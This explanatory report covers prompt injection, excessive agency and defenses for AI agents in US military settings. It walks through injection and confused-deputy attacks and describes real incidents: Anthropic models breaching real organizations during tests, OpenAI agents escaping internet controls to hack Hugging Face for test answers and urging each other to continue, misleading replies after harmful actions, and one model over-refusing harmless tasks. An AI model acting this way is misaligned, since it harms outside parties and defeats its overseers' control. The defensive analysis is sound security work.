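Code review agents have the same weakness. The model has to read the comments in the new code, so whoever submits a change also writes part of the model's context. A hostile contributor can try to hide a flaw in the code and also use the comments to influence the model's review.

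A coding agent may also hold build credentials, the keys that let software fetch private code, sign a finished program or publish it. Signing is particularly sensitive because other computers check the signature before installing the program. If an attacker gets an agent to sign an altered program, those computers may install it because the signature is genuine.

Access to a command line makes this worse, because the agent can then do almost anything the user's account can do. In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the maintainers wrote that a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether that access came through MCP or was built into the product. In their view, what MCP adds is an easier way to combine tools. Users routinely connect tools from several suppliers, so the risk depends on the whole set. A tool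 that reads private files and a tool that posts to a website may each pass review, but together they give an attacker a way to steal the files.

Coding agents resisted injection better than tool-calling agents in the public competition described earlier, but that result is weak evidence about the security of a badly configured agent that holds a signing key.

Public reporting does not establish which coding agents military software teams use. On February 19, 2026, the Pentagon's AI office and the Army asked companies to offer commercial coding tools for the whole department, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon seeks AI enabled coding tools*. They wanted products that could carry out multi-part engineering tasks with little human intervention, and wrote that developers lacked "standardized, enterprise-wide access" to such tools, as DefenseScoop reported. That suggests some teams used whatever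 their own command had approved and others used none.

The Pentagon has since set rules for AI-generated code in *Accelerated Mission Software* (DoW, 2026), a department-wide instruction on software development in force since September 8. AI-generated code is treated as "unverified input" that must pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. Developers may not put non-public code into AI services that the department neither runs nor has approved, and each team must record which models and versions it used.

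These rules should catch some planted flaws, and the records would help a team find affected code if a model later proved to be compromised. But a review of finished code comes too late to stop an agent from leaking a key while it works. The leak happens through the commands the agent runs, and the code it hands over may have nothing wrong with it.

Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, Pentagon guidance for software teams, says a team that develops on a less protected network at Impact Level 2 and deploys at Level 5 must still meet Level 5's constraints on everything it produces. It also says that agents make it harder to document where code came from.

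### Three flaws disclosed in 2025

The best-documented cases involve the software that connects agents to tools. One was a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program developers use to test MCP servers (CVE-2025-49596, fixed in version 0.14.1). The program did not verify where its input came from, so an attacker could send it a crafted message and run code on the developer's computer. This was an ordinary software bug that an attacker could exploit without misleading a model, but it exposed developers' computers, which tend to hold source code and keys.

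Another case involved the MCP server for GitHub, a website that hosts code repositories. The user gave the server blanket permission to act for them, which could cover reading and writing in all their public and private repositories. According to the NSA, a malicious or compromised tool could therefore copy sensitive material from a private repository and publish it in a public one without the user's knowledge. The NSA mentions no patched version. Because the permission was too broad, the natural remedy is a credential limited to one repository.

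The third involved an add-on that connects agents to the messaging service WhatsApp. Researchers showed that if a user also connected a malicious MCP server, that server's tool descriptions could make the client expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The server switched from a harmless description to a hostile one after its second use, so a user who inspected it at installation would have found nothing wrong. The WhatsApp add-on worked as designed throughout, and fixing it alone would not have removed the problem, because the client let one supplier's text influence how it used another supplier's tool.

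The NSA describes these as issues that people had "identified and/or exploited", but does not say which ones attackers had used. These cases show that such flaws occur in real products, but not how often.

### Safeguards around a tool

Organizations can restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend. This guards against squatting and against tools that staff connect without review. The NSA adds that many popular MCP servers are no longer maintained, and advises organizations to audit the code, run servers locally where possible and scan their networks for unapproved servers. An approved list does not stop hostile results, however, because a legitimate tool still passes on whatever a vendor wrote.

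Pinning a tool means running only the version that someone reviewed. The client can store a hash of the tool's code and description and refuse to run the tool if either changes, which would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp case. A signature also shows who released the version. But a unit can't pin code that runs on a supplier's server, where the behavior may change while the description stays the same. Pinning also delays fixes. A team that pinned an older MCP Inspector and forgot about it would still have the flaw that version 0.14.1 fixed.

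Checks on arguments work best in ordinary software outside the model, because text in the context can't make that software skip them. The table shows invented rules that the brigade might use to check an order.

| Argument | Rule in the ordering software | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Part number | Must fit equipment that the brigade owns | The wrong part for a generator it does own |
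| Quantity | At most three months' normal use | A needless order just below the limit |
| Vendor | Must be on the approved list | An approved vendor who sent the hostile email |
| Delivery address | Set by the software, so the model cannot supply one | Nothing by this route |

The approach in the last row is the strongest because it removes the choice. It suits narrow tools such as an order form but works poorly for a command line, where the argument is a small program that may do harm in more ways than any list of rules can cover.

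Credentials are less useful to a thief if they expire quickly. A stolen key may work for as long as 90 days if that is its lifetime, but a token that expires after ten minutes is useless by the time most thieves could sell it. Tying each token to one service also helps. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids a server to accept any token that was not issued for it, so a token stolen from the parts catalog should not give access to the ordering system. Neither measure hinders an attacker who steers the assistant instead of stealing from it, because the assistant will fetch a fresh token whenever it needs one and use it on the attacker's behalf.

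A sandbox is a closed environment in which a tool can reach only the files, programs and network addresses it needs. The NSA recommends sandboxing every tool with isolation features already in Windows and Linux, and filtering outgoing connections. For a coding agent, this is probably the most useful single measure because it limits what any command can do, including commands that no rule covers. But the agent's code eventually has to leave the sandbox, along with any flaw an attacker has planted in it. The sandbox also needs some openings, which an attacker can use. For example, a filter that lets an agent reach GitHub for its work would not have stopped a leak from a private repository to a public one, because both are at the same address.

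The remaining safeguard is to have a separate program check permission at every call, based on which person the agent is working for, which tool it is calling and with what arguments. This stops stale decisions like the one in the scheduling example. It can also prevent the assistant from acting as a confused deputy, provided that it checks the clerk's permissions as well as the assistant's. But it can establish only whether the clerk *may* order filters from this vendor. If the clerk may, the check will approve the order even if a hostile email has caused the assistant to request twice as many filters as the brigade needs.

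## What happens when an agent can do more than its task needs?

The more access the brigade's supply-planning assistant has beyond what it needs to order filters, the more an attacker can do by misleading it. A military unit also controls access more directly than any other part of the problem. It can't retrain a commercial model to resist injection, but it can decide which tools and accounts the model gets.

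The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* uses the term "excessive agency" regardless of what caused the model to malfunction, so the term covers accidental errors as well as attacks.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection came first again, although it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says security teams work hard to stop injection, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the numbers would look the same if experts overrated the risk. This doubt does not apply to excessive agency. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company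 Zenity, called it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly.

### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes. The first is excessive functionality, which means that an agent's tools can do things its task doesn't require. The brigade's assistant has to read vendors' emails, but its mail tool may also be able to send and delete messages. Sometimes the extra function comes from a tool that developers tried, replaced and forgot to disconnect. The remedy is to choose or build a tool with fewer functions.

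Permissions determine what other systems allow the tool to do. Suppose a headquarters has an assistant that tells soldiers how much leave they have left, and it looks up the answer with an account that can open and change every soldier's record. A soldier might get it to reveal someone else's medical leave. Read-only access would prevent changes, and limiting each lookup to the records the soldier asking is allowed to see would prevent the leak. OWASP advises enforcing such limits in the database rather than relying on the model to decide what it may do.

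An agent has too much autonomy when it can take a high-impact action that nobody has independently confirmed. For example, an agent that reschedules fuel convoys needs the function and the permission to change the schedule. If it can also send the new schedule to drivers before a dispatcher has checked it, a false report of a closed road could leave a unit without fuel. The scheduling software should require the dispatcher's approval.

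Fixing any one of these causes can be enough to stop an attack. In OWASP's example, as in the inbox attack described earlier, a hostile email makes an assistant forward private messages. A tool that could only read mail, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each have prevented this. All three are still worth having, because a software update may add a function, an administrator may widen a permission, and a busy user may press "send" without reading.

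Least privilege covers functions and permissions. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to the US standards agency from the Washington think tank FDD, recommends that federal buyers also require "least agency", an OWASP principle that an agent should get only the autonomy its task requires. FDD argues that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which the agent had permission to do something it should never have been able to do. It cites no figures to support "most", but its method is useful. Designers identify the worst thing the agent could do under any failure and make it impossible. For the supply assistant, the worst outcome might be sending the brigade's complete stock list to an outsider, and the remedy would be to let it email only people on an approved list. FDD concedes that this works best for dangers that designers can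 define in advance.

Excess access tends to build up because the person setting permissions usually learns about too little access sooner than too much. If the assistant has too little, an order fails and the clerk complains that afternoon, but excess access causes no visible problem until someone abuses it. It can also be hard to know what an open-ended agent will need.

### The confused deputy in a procurement office

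A scenario from ASD's ACSC and the other Five Eyes cyber agencies shows how excess permissions turn an agent into a confused deputy. An organization uses a procurement agent to approve purchases and write to vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them.

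An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow. The tool has no authority to spend money, but the agent does. The attacker uses the tool to send the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm. The organization had judged the tool low-risk based on the tool's own capabilities, overlooking that an attacker could use it to influence the agent.

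The audit log looks legitimate because every entry is true. The procurement agent approved the payment with its own credentials and had permission to do so. An ordinary log would not record why the agent approved the payment, which is what an investigator most needs to know.

| Question | Typical log entry | What would reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The procurement agent | The tool that made the request |
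| Did they have permission? | Yes, the agent may approve payments | No, the tool may not |
| What happened? | The agent approved a payment to a vendor | The same |
| What prompted it? | Often nothing | The text that reached the agent just before |

Software that looks for unusual behavior may not help either, since approving payments is this agent's normal work. The software might flag an odd amount or a new bank account, but it has little to detect if an attacker keeps to ordinary sums and times.

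As with the clerk's orders, the remedy is to check the requester's rights as well as the agent's. The payment system would then reject the request, because the minor tool has no right to approve anything. This is harder when an agent starts work on its own, for example when a contract is about to expire, because there is no requester to check. The organization then has to attach permissions to the task, such as permission to renew the contract at no more than last year's price.

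In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the group allowed to delete logs. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

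### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage without being attacked, by pursuing its goal in a way its operators did not intend. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. Similarly, if the brigade's assistant were told never to run out of filters, it could order a five-year supply and use up the budget for tires.

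The cause affects which safeguards work. Scanning for injected instructions is useless in the filter example because nobody has injected any. Clearer goals and better training may help with a badly pursued goal but do little against a forged stock list. Limits on permissions help in both cases, since a cap on order size applies no matter why the assistant tries to exceed it.

Two AI companies disclosed serious cases of the second kind in the summer of 2026. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations during tests. The company later found a fourth. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. Claude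 Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one, which had a similar name, then copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody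 had authorized the attack. None of the original instructions had specified which systems were in scope, so a clear statement of scope might have helped with Opus 4.7, though probably less with Mythos 5.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or had pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It also thinks similar incidents are unlikely in ordinary use, because the testers had told the models to carry out cyberattacks and had left off the safeguards that come with its products. This is less reassuring for a military cyber unit, because some of its agents may be assigned to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended. In OWASP's terms, the models had a permission that their task did not need.

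The OpenAI case was larger. In July 2026, agents that the company was testing on difficult hacking problems got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, the model repository, to look for answers to the test. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the right answer but kept going because they had inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

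The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to exchange messages. When one paused because its next action looked unauthorized, another told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. That message resembles a prompt injection because its sender had no authority over the other agent, although no human attacker wrote it. When agents take instructions from each other, it can therefore be hard to distinguish an attack from a badly pursued goal.

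OpenAI was slow to recognize the problem. One of its teams had noticed improper messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant those findings were. An alert on July 19 led investigators to the full extent of the activity. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed out that the testers had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the incident does not show how the company's products behave in normal use.

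Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's purchases of defensive cyber products, called the Hugging Face attack a "reality check", according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. He said nobody had intended the attack and asked his audience to imagine what an adversary could do on purpose.

### The Army's cyber-defense agents

Sok was asking companies to supply agents for Project Griffin, an Army pilot program. The agents would take in data from the Army's network sensors and respond to intrusions automatically, using seven kinds of command, from temporary firewall blocks to fixing vulnerabilities. Such agents need considerable power to be useful, but an agent that can block traffic can also cut off a supply unit by mistake. Sok warned that vulnerable agents would leave the Army more exposed than before.

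The Army's published requirements for Griffin address several of these risks. The third column of the table gives the main weakness of each.

| Requirement | Risk it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence thresholds that administrators can set, adjust and audit | The agent acts on a false alarm | Confident mistakes, including ones an attacker provokes |
| A "master kill switch" that stops pending higher-level actions within seconds | The agent keeps doing harm | Actions it has already finished |
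| An "undo" function for the agent's commands | A wrong block or change stays in place | Harm done before anyone reverses it |
| A complete, automatic audit trail | Nobody can tell what the agent did | Misuse in the agent's own name |

A confidence threshold sets how sure the system must be before it takes a particular action. An agent might block one laptop at 80 percent confidence but require 99 percent before it disconnects a server. High thresholds are necessary because attacks are rare. Suppose the sensors record a million events a day, of which ten are attacks, and the agent blocks 99 percent of attacks and 0.1 percent of harmless events. It will block about ten attacks and 1,000 harmless events, so around 99 percent of its blocks will be wrong. A stricter threshold that blocks only one in 100,000 harmless events would reduce the wrong blocks to about ten a day, but it might also let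 two of the ten attacks through.

These calculations also depend on the confidence score being meaningful. The agent computes the score from data that an intruder may be able to influence, so an intruder who wants the agent to block something important could try to raise the score. The Army can reduce this risk by exempting critical systems from automatic blocking, whatever the score.

The kill switch depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. If an operator takes five minutes to notice, an agent that issues one command a second will have issued 300. A rate limit of one command a minute would leave five to reverse. OWASP classes rate limits and logging as measures that reduce damage without preventing it. A rate limit would also slow the agent's response to a real attack, which is the reason for having the agent.

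Undoing a command restores a setting, but it can't always reverse the consequences. An administrator can lift a firewall block in moments, but if the block has already delayed a medical evacuation request by an hour, lifting it doesn't recover the lost time. The undo function therefore makes temporary blocks much safer, but it helps less with changes that other people quickly come to depend on.

The audit trail could expose a confused deputy only if it recorded which sensor data or message led to each command. The Army asked for a "complete" trail, which could include that information, but a trail that listed only the commands would have the same gap as the procurement log.

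Griffin drew more than 100 submissions, and two companies remained by October 12. The Army has not decided how independently their agents will act. In AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, described agents responding "in conjunction with a human operator", or perhaps autonomously in the future. He acknowledged that policy and legal questions remain.

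Army Cyber Command is also building its own agents. In April 2026, it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*, the group trains each agent for a human specialist's job, such as data engineer or analyst. The command has avoided commercial frontier models for this work, partly because of their cost.

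The task force releases its agents in stages. They first work in a sandbox, where people watch them, correct their mistakes and retrain them. Later they work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network, where people still check their work. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) that the command gradually relaxes the restrictions as agents learn. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. In October, Eubank said all work still had a human in the loop.

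Staged release limits the harm from mistakes nobody anticipated, because the first ones happen where they can't damage anything. But good behavior in a sandbox may not carry over to a live network. Anthropic's models did harm on real systems while describing them as simulated, and an agent trained mostly in exercises might make the same error. The people who correct an agent also supply its new training data, so a careless or hostile reviewer could teach it bad habits.

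Eubank also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". This is good news, but it is weak evidence that they won't stray unless we know how many tasks they have done and how the command would detect straying. If the agents had completed 1,000 independent tasks without straying, the true rate of straying could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving for weeks before the company understood what was happening.

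### What weakens human approval

Both programs rely on people to catch what the other controls miss. The protection this gives depends on how many decisions people have to make and how well they can judge each one.

Volume is the most obvious difficulty. If an agent asks one operator for 400 approvals in an eight-hour shift, the operator has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. His teams of agents check in with human teams daily, and at that pace one day's output would equal about three months of an officer's work. Nobody can review that much work in a day, so the reviewer has to sample it or rely on a summary.

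Habit makes this worse. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the operator with 400 requests a shift will see a harmful one about every two and a half shifts, with hundreds of sound requests to approve in between. After a few weeks, approval may become automatic. The operator has little reason to slow down, since refusing a valid request delays colleagues and approving requests has never caused trouble. The approval log will then list a person's authorization for every action, including the harmful one.

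The reviewer may also depend on the agent's own account of its actions. In the public injection competition described earlier, agents often took a harmful action and then gave the user a normal-looking reply. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A person who reads only the agent's explanation could make the same mistake, especially under time pressure.

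Human approval works better when few actions require it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend requiring it for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and having the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions qualify. The approval screen should show the actual command and its target instead of the model's description. A unit could insert a few harmless test requests that operators ought to refuse and count how many they approve. If operators approve most of them, the unit should not rely on approval as a safeguard.

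### The dispute over autonomy

The Five Eyes agencies advise organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They argue that agents may behave unexpectedly and that methods for testing and securing them are still immature, so organizations should put containing risk and being able to reverse actions ahead of efficiency. The US National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, helped write the guidance. Defending a military network is a sensitive task, so Griffin appears to conflict with this advice.

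Army leaders respond that waiting is also risky. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes a half-day exercise that the Army held with 14 technology executives on April 27, 2026. In the scenario, set in 2027, an adversary used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defenses, arguably faster than people could respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that Eubank said afterward that it was "just unrealistic" to tell people to patch faster. He wants a policy setting how much risk the Army will accept from agents in different situations. Pugh suggested that the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime.

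The exercise illustrates the Army's worry but does not show it is correct, because the organizers built the speed of the attacks into the scenario. It was also a discussion rather than a detailed simulation, and some of the companies present sell AI or security products. Eubank said the Army was in the "very nascent stage" of learning to defend the AI it uses, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Yet he warned that if AI merely assists people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe".

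The two sides are closer than these statements suggest. The Australian Signals Directorate, whose cyber center led the work on the Five Eyes guidance, also thinks agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders if organizations start with lower-risk uses and expand gradually. Task Force Lexington's staged release follows that pattern, though its starting point is more sensitive. The two sides would disagree less if the Army judged risk by the action instead of the agent. Blocking one office laptop for ten minutes may well be low-risk, even on a sensitive network, while changing the software on a command post's servers is not.

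The case for caution is much stronger for offensive agents. Army Cyber Command is developing a program, ECHOTRIBBLE, for agents that would find and "neutralize" targets in an adversary's systems, according to documents described in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called this "incredibly dangerous" and pointed to AI systems that had attacked unintended targets. The Army may be unable to undo a command on someone else's network, and an agent that picks the wrong target may harm a hospital or a neutral country.

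For defensive agents, the dispute could largely be settled by measurement. Let *a* be the number of real attacks a day and *d* the extra damage each one does while the agent waits for approval. Let *w* be the number of wrong actions a day that a reviewer would have stopped, and *c* the damage from each. Acting without approval does less harm on average when

*a* × *d* > *w* × *c*.

Suppose there are two attacks a day and waiting for approval leads to ten hours of lost work for each, or 20 hours in total. If reviewers stop 50 wrong blocks a day that would each have lost half an hour of work, approval saves 25 hours, more than the 20 lost, and is worth keeping. In a war with 20 attacks a day, waiting would lose 200 hours, which supports Pugh's argument for accepting more risk. But an enemy would also have more reason to deceive the agents in wartime. If deception raised the number of wrong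 blocks to 500 a day, approval would save 250 hours and again be worth keeping, assuming reviewers could still keep up. Averages are a poor guide to rare disasters, so actions that could cause one need a separate rule.

The Army would therefore need to know how quickly real intrusions cause damage compared with how long approval takes. If damage typically takes an hour and approval takes two minutes, autonomy gains little. The Army would also need to know the agents' error rates on live networks, both in normal conditions and while a red team tries to mislead them, and the share of bad requests that reviewers refuse. Army leaders have not published these figures. Eubank's comparison of two days with six months measures speed but not errors.

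The current period of human review is a good time to collect this evidence, because each justified refusal records a mistake that an unsupervised agent would have made. Once the governance board lets an agent work alone on a task, those records stop unless the command keeps sending a random share of the agent's actions to a reviewer.

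## Which defenses hold against a determined attacker?

Some defenses against prompt injection try to detect hostile text before the model receives it, some make the model less likely to follow that text, and others restrict what a misled model can do. Only the restrictions offer guarantees against an attacker who keeps trying. Those guarantees are limited to specific actions, and the restrictions usually mean that the agent completes fewer tasks.

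### Filters and false alarms

A detection filter is a program, often a small model, that examines each incoming document or tool result and flags suspected injections. Like the Army's cyber-defense agents, it has to find rare attacks among many harmless inputs. Suppose a command's systems take in one million documents, ten of them malicious. Suppose also that the filter catches 99 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

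| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Documents received | 10 | 999,990 |
| Documents flagged | about 10 | about 10,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to find the ten correctly flagged documents. A setting that flagged fewer documents would raise fewer false alarms but usually miss more attacks.

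The system could instead block flagged documents automatically, but this interrupts work because an agent may read many documents for one task. If the brigade's supply-planning assistant reads 20 harmless emails and records to fill each order, and any flag stops the task, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would stop about 18 percent of orders (1 − 0.99²⁰).

This drawback appeared in an early test, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In the test, an agent carries out 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and messaging service. Combining these tasks with attackers' goals gave 629 security cases. Software checks the simulated accounts afterward to see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. A filter that stopped the agent at any alarm cut attackers' success against OpenAI's GPT-4o from about half of the cases to 8 percent.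 However, it also cut the share of cases in which the agent completed the user's task without harmful side effects from 50 to 21 percent. Part of that drop comes from correct alarms, since stopping the agent also ends the user's task, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that the filter raised too many false alarms as well.

Buyers need task completion rates as well as attack success rates to compare filters, because filters that block attacks equally well can differ greatly in how many tasks the agent completes. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) reports a comparison in which two filters each reduced attack success from 17.5 to 7.5 percent. The agent completed 40 percent of its tasks with one filter and 90 percent with the other.

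David C of the NCSC warns against filters that look for known hostile phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) calls detection in general an arms race that "guarantees nothing". A filter can't guarantee protection, but it can still stop attackers who reuse old text. If the brigade receives 500 emails a day and the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of them, it raises about five false alarms. A clerk can check those in a few minutes if the filter holds suspicious emails for review instead of deleting them.

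### Making the model harder to mislead

Developers can also help the model recognize which text it should not obey. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this, developed at Microsoft. The simplest puts markers before and after the untrusted text. A stronger version puts a marker between the words, and the strongest converts the text into a standard encoding that a capable model can still read. In each case, the standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

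The tests of spotlighting used GPT models from 2023 and 1,000 artificial documents that contained simple attacks. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore instructions in the documents made almost no difference. Markers at the start and end of the documents cut the attack success rate by about half. Markers between the words reduced it from about 50 percent to 3.1 percent when the model wrote summaries, and encoding the documents reduced it to zero.

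Markers between words did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding reduced them sharply, though GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Spotlighting could therefore be useful with little loss of performance, but the tests used simple attacks on models that OpenAI has long since replaced. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Google's version made Gemini less likely to follow injected text and mostly preserved the quality of its summaries, but would probably work poorly in some circumstances.

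Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source. They create examples in which instructions from different sources conflict, then train the model to follow the one with more authority. OpenAI proposed this method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which compares existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full administrator rights. For the brigade, the platform's safety rules might rank first, followed by the supply officer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and, last, anything in an email.

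OpenAI's original method ranked instructions in three levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five and penalizes some mistakes more heavily during training. For example, the penalty is larger for letting an email override a safety rule than for breaking a lower-ranked rule.

Newer models resist standard attacks much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases on each of five models in an extended version of AgentDojo. With no added defense, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ranking instructions, since developers change many things between models. A low attack success rate can also mean the model is too weak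 to carry out the attacker's task. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded only 2.1 percent of the time, but that model completed 28 percent of its ordinary tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking GPT-5.5's zero result as evidence of general immunity. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed tests often overstate protection and that many defenses with near-zero attack success rates failed once attackers adapted to them, although some designs that restrict the agent still helped.

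*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain mostly repeats of the same one, so its size is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it.

A supply section gets most of this protection from the model's developer without any work of its own, and marking incoming emails takes little effort. But the protection may make the assistant refuse harmless requests, leaving clerks to place some routine orders by hand. In the extended AgentDojo, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks with no attack present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks, so it would probably refuse less often in a real office.

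### Dropping the model's privileges

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who can mislead a model has direct access to all its tools, and to limit those tools accordingly. He also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista.

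If the assistant has read text by several authors, it should be able to do only what the user and all of those authors may do:

allowed actions = user's rights ∩ author 1's rights ∩ author 2's rights ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means "what both sets have in common". A vendor is allowed to send the brigade a quotation but isn't allowed to read its stock list or place orders on its behalf. So after the assistant reads the vendor's email, it shouldn't be able to read the stock list or place orders either.

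Applied strictly, this would stop the assistant from ordering at a price that a vendor had emailed. Designers avoid this problem by splitting the work between two components. One reads the email with almost no privileges and passes on only a number. The other places the order with the clerk's rights and never receives the email.

The rule also requires the system to track who wrote each piece of text. If the maintenance shop forwards a vendor's message, the forwarded part should carry the vendor's rights, not the shop's. Ordinary email software doesn't reliably track who wrote each part of a message.

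### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees. The table adapts them to the supply office.

| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What hostile text could still do |
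|---|---|---|
| Action selector | It picks one of a few fixed actions, such as opening the stock report, and never receives the result | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | It fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any email | Change the details of an order already in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each vendor's email and may return only a price | Falsify that vendor's price |
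| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs the work without reading the emails, and a model without tools reads them | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | It writes a complete program for the task before any model reads the emails | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimization | It turns the clerk's request into a database query, then deletes the request before writing its answer | Influence the answer through the records it finds |

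The first design gives the strongest protection but is the least useful, since the assistant can't summarize the report it opens. The last design protects more against a hostile or careless user than against a hostile vendor, because it removes the user's wording before the model writes its answer.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a very simple form of planning ahead. The model chose the tools it needed before reading any outside text, and the software switched off the rest. This limited successful attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5 percent of cases, because many tasks required only reading, while the attacker needed the agent to send or change something. The method could not help in the 17 percent of cases where the user's task needed every tool the attacker wanted. The brigade has this problem whenever the clerk asks the assistant to order something, because the ordering tool has to stay on.

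### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known "code, then execute" design. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to find the cheapest generator filters in this week's vendor emails and order twelve.

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, extracts a price from each, picks the lowest price from an approved vendor and orders twelve filters.
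2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the emails and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. When the program needs a price, the interpreter sends the email to a second model, the "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Any value computed from others inherits their records, so the lowest price still counts as information from a vendor.
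5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against rules that people wrote in advance. One rule might let a vendor's email supply a price but not a delivery address. Another might forbid sending anything based on the stock list outside the brigade.

If a vendor's email contains an instruction to send out the stock list, only the quarantined model receives it. That model can't send anything, and the program has no step that sends the list. Engineers call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted text can't add actions to those the plan allows.

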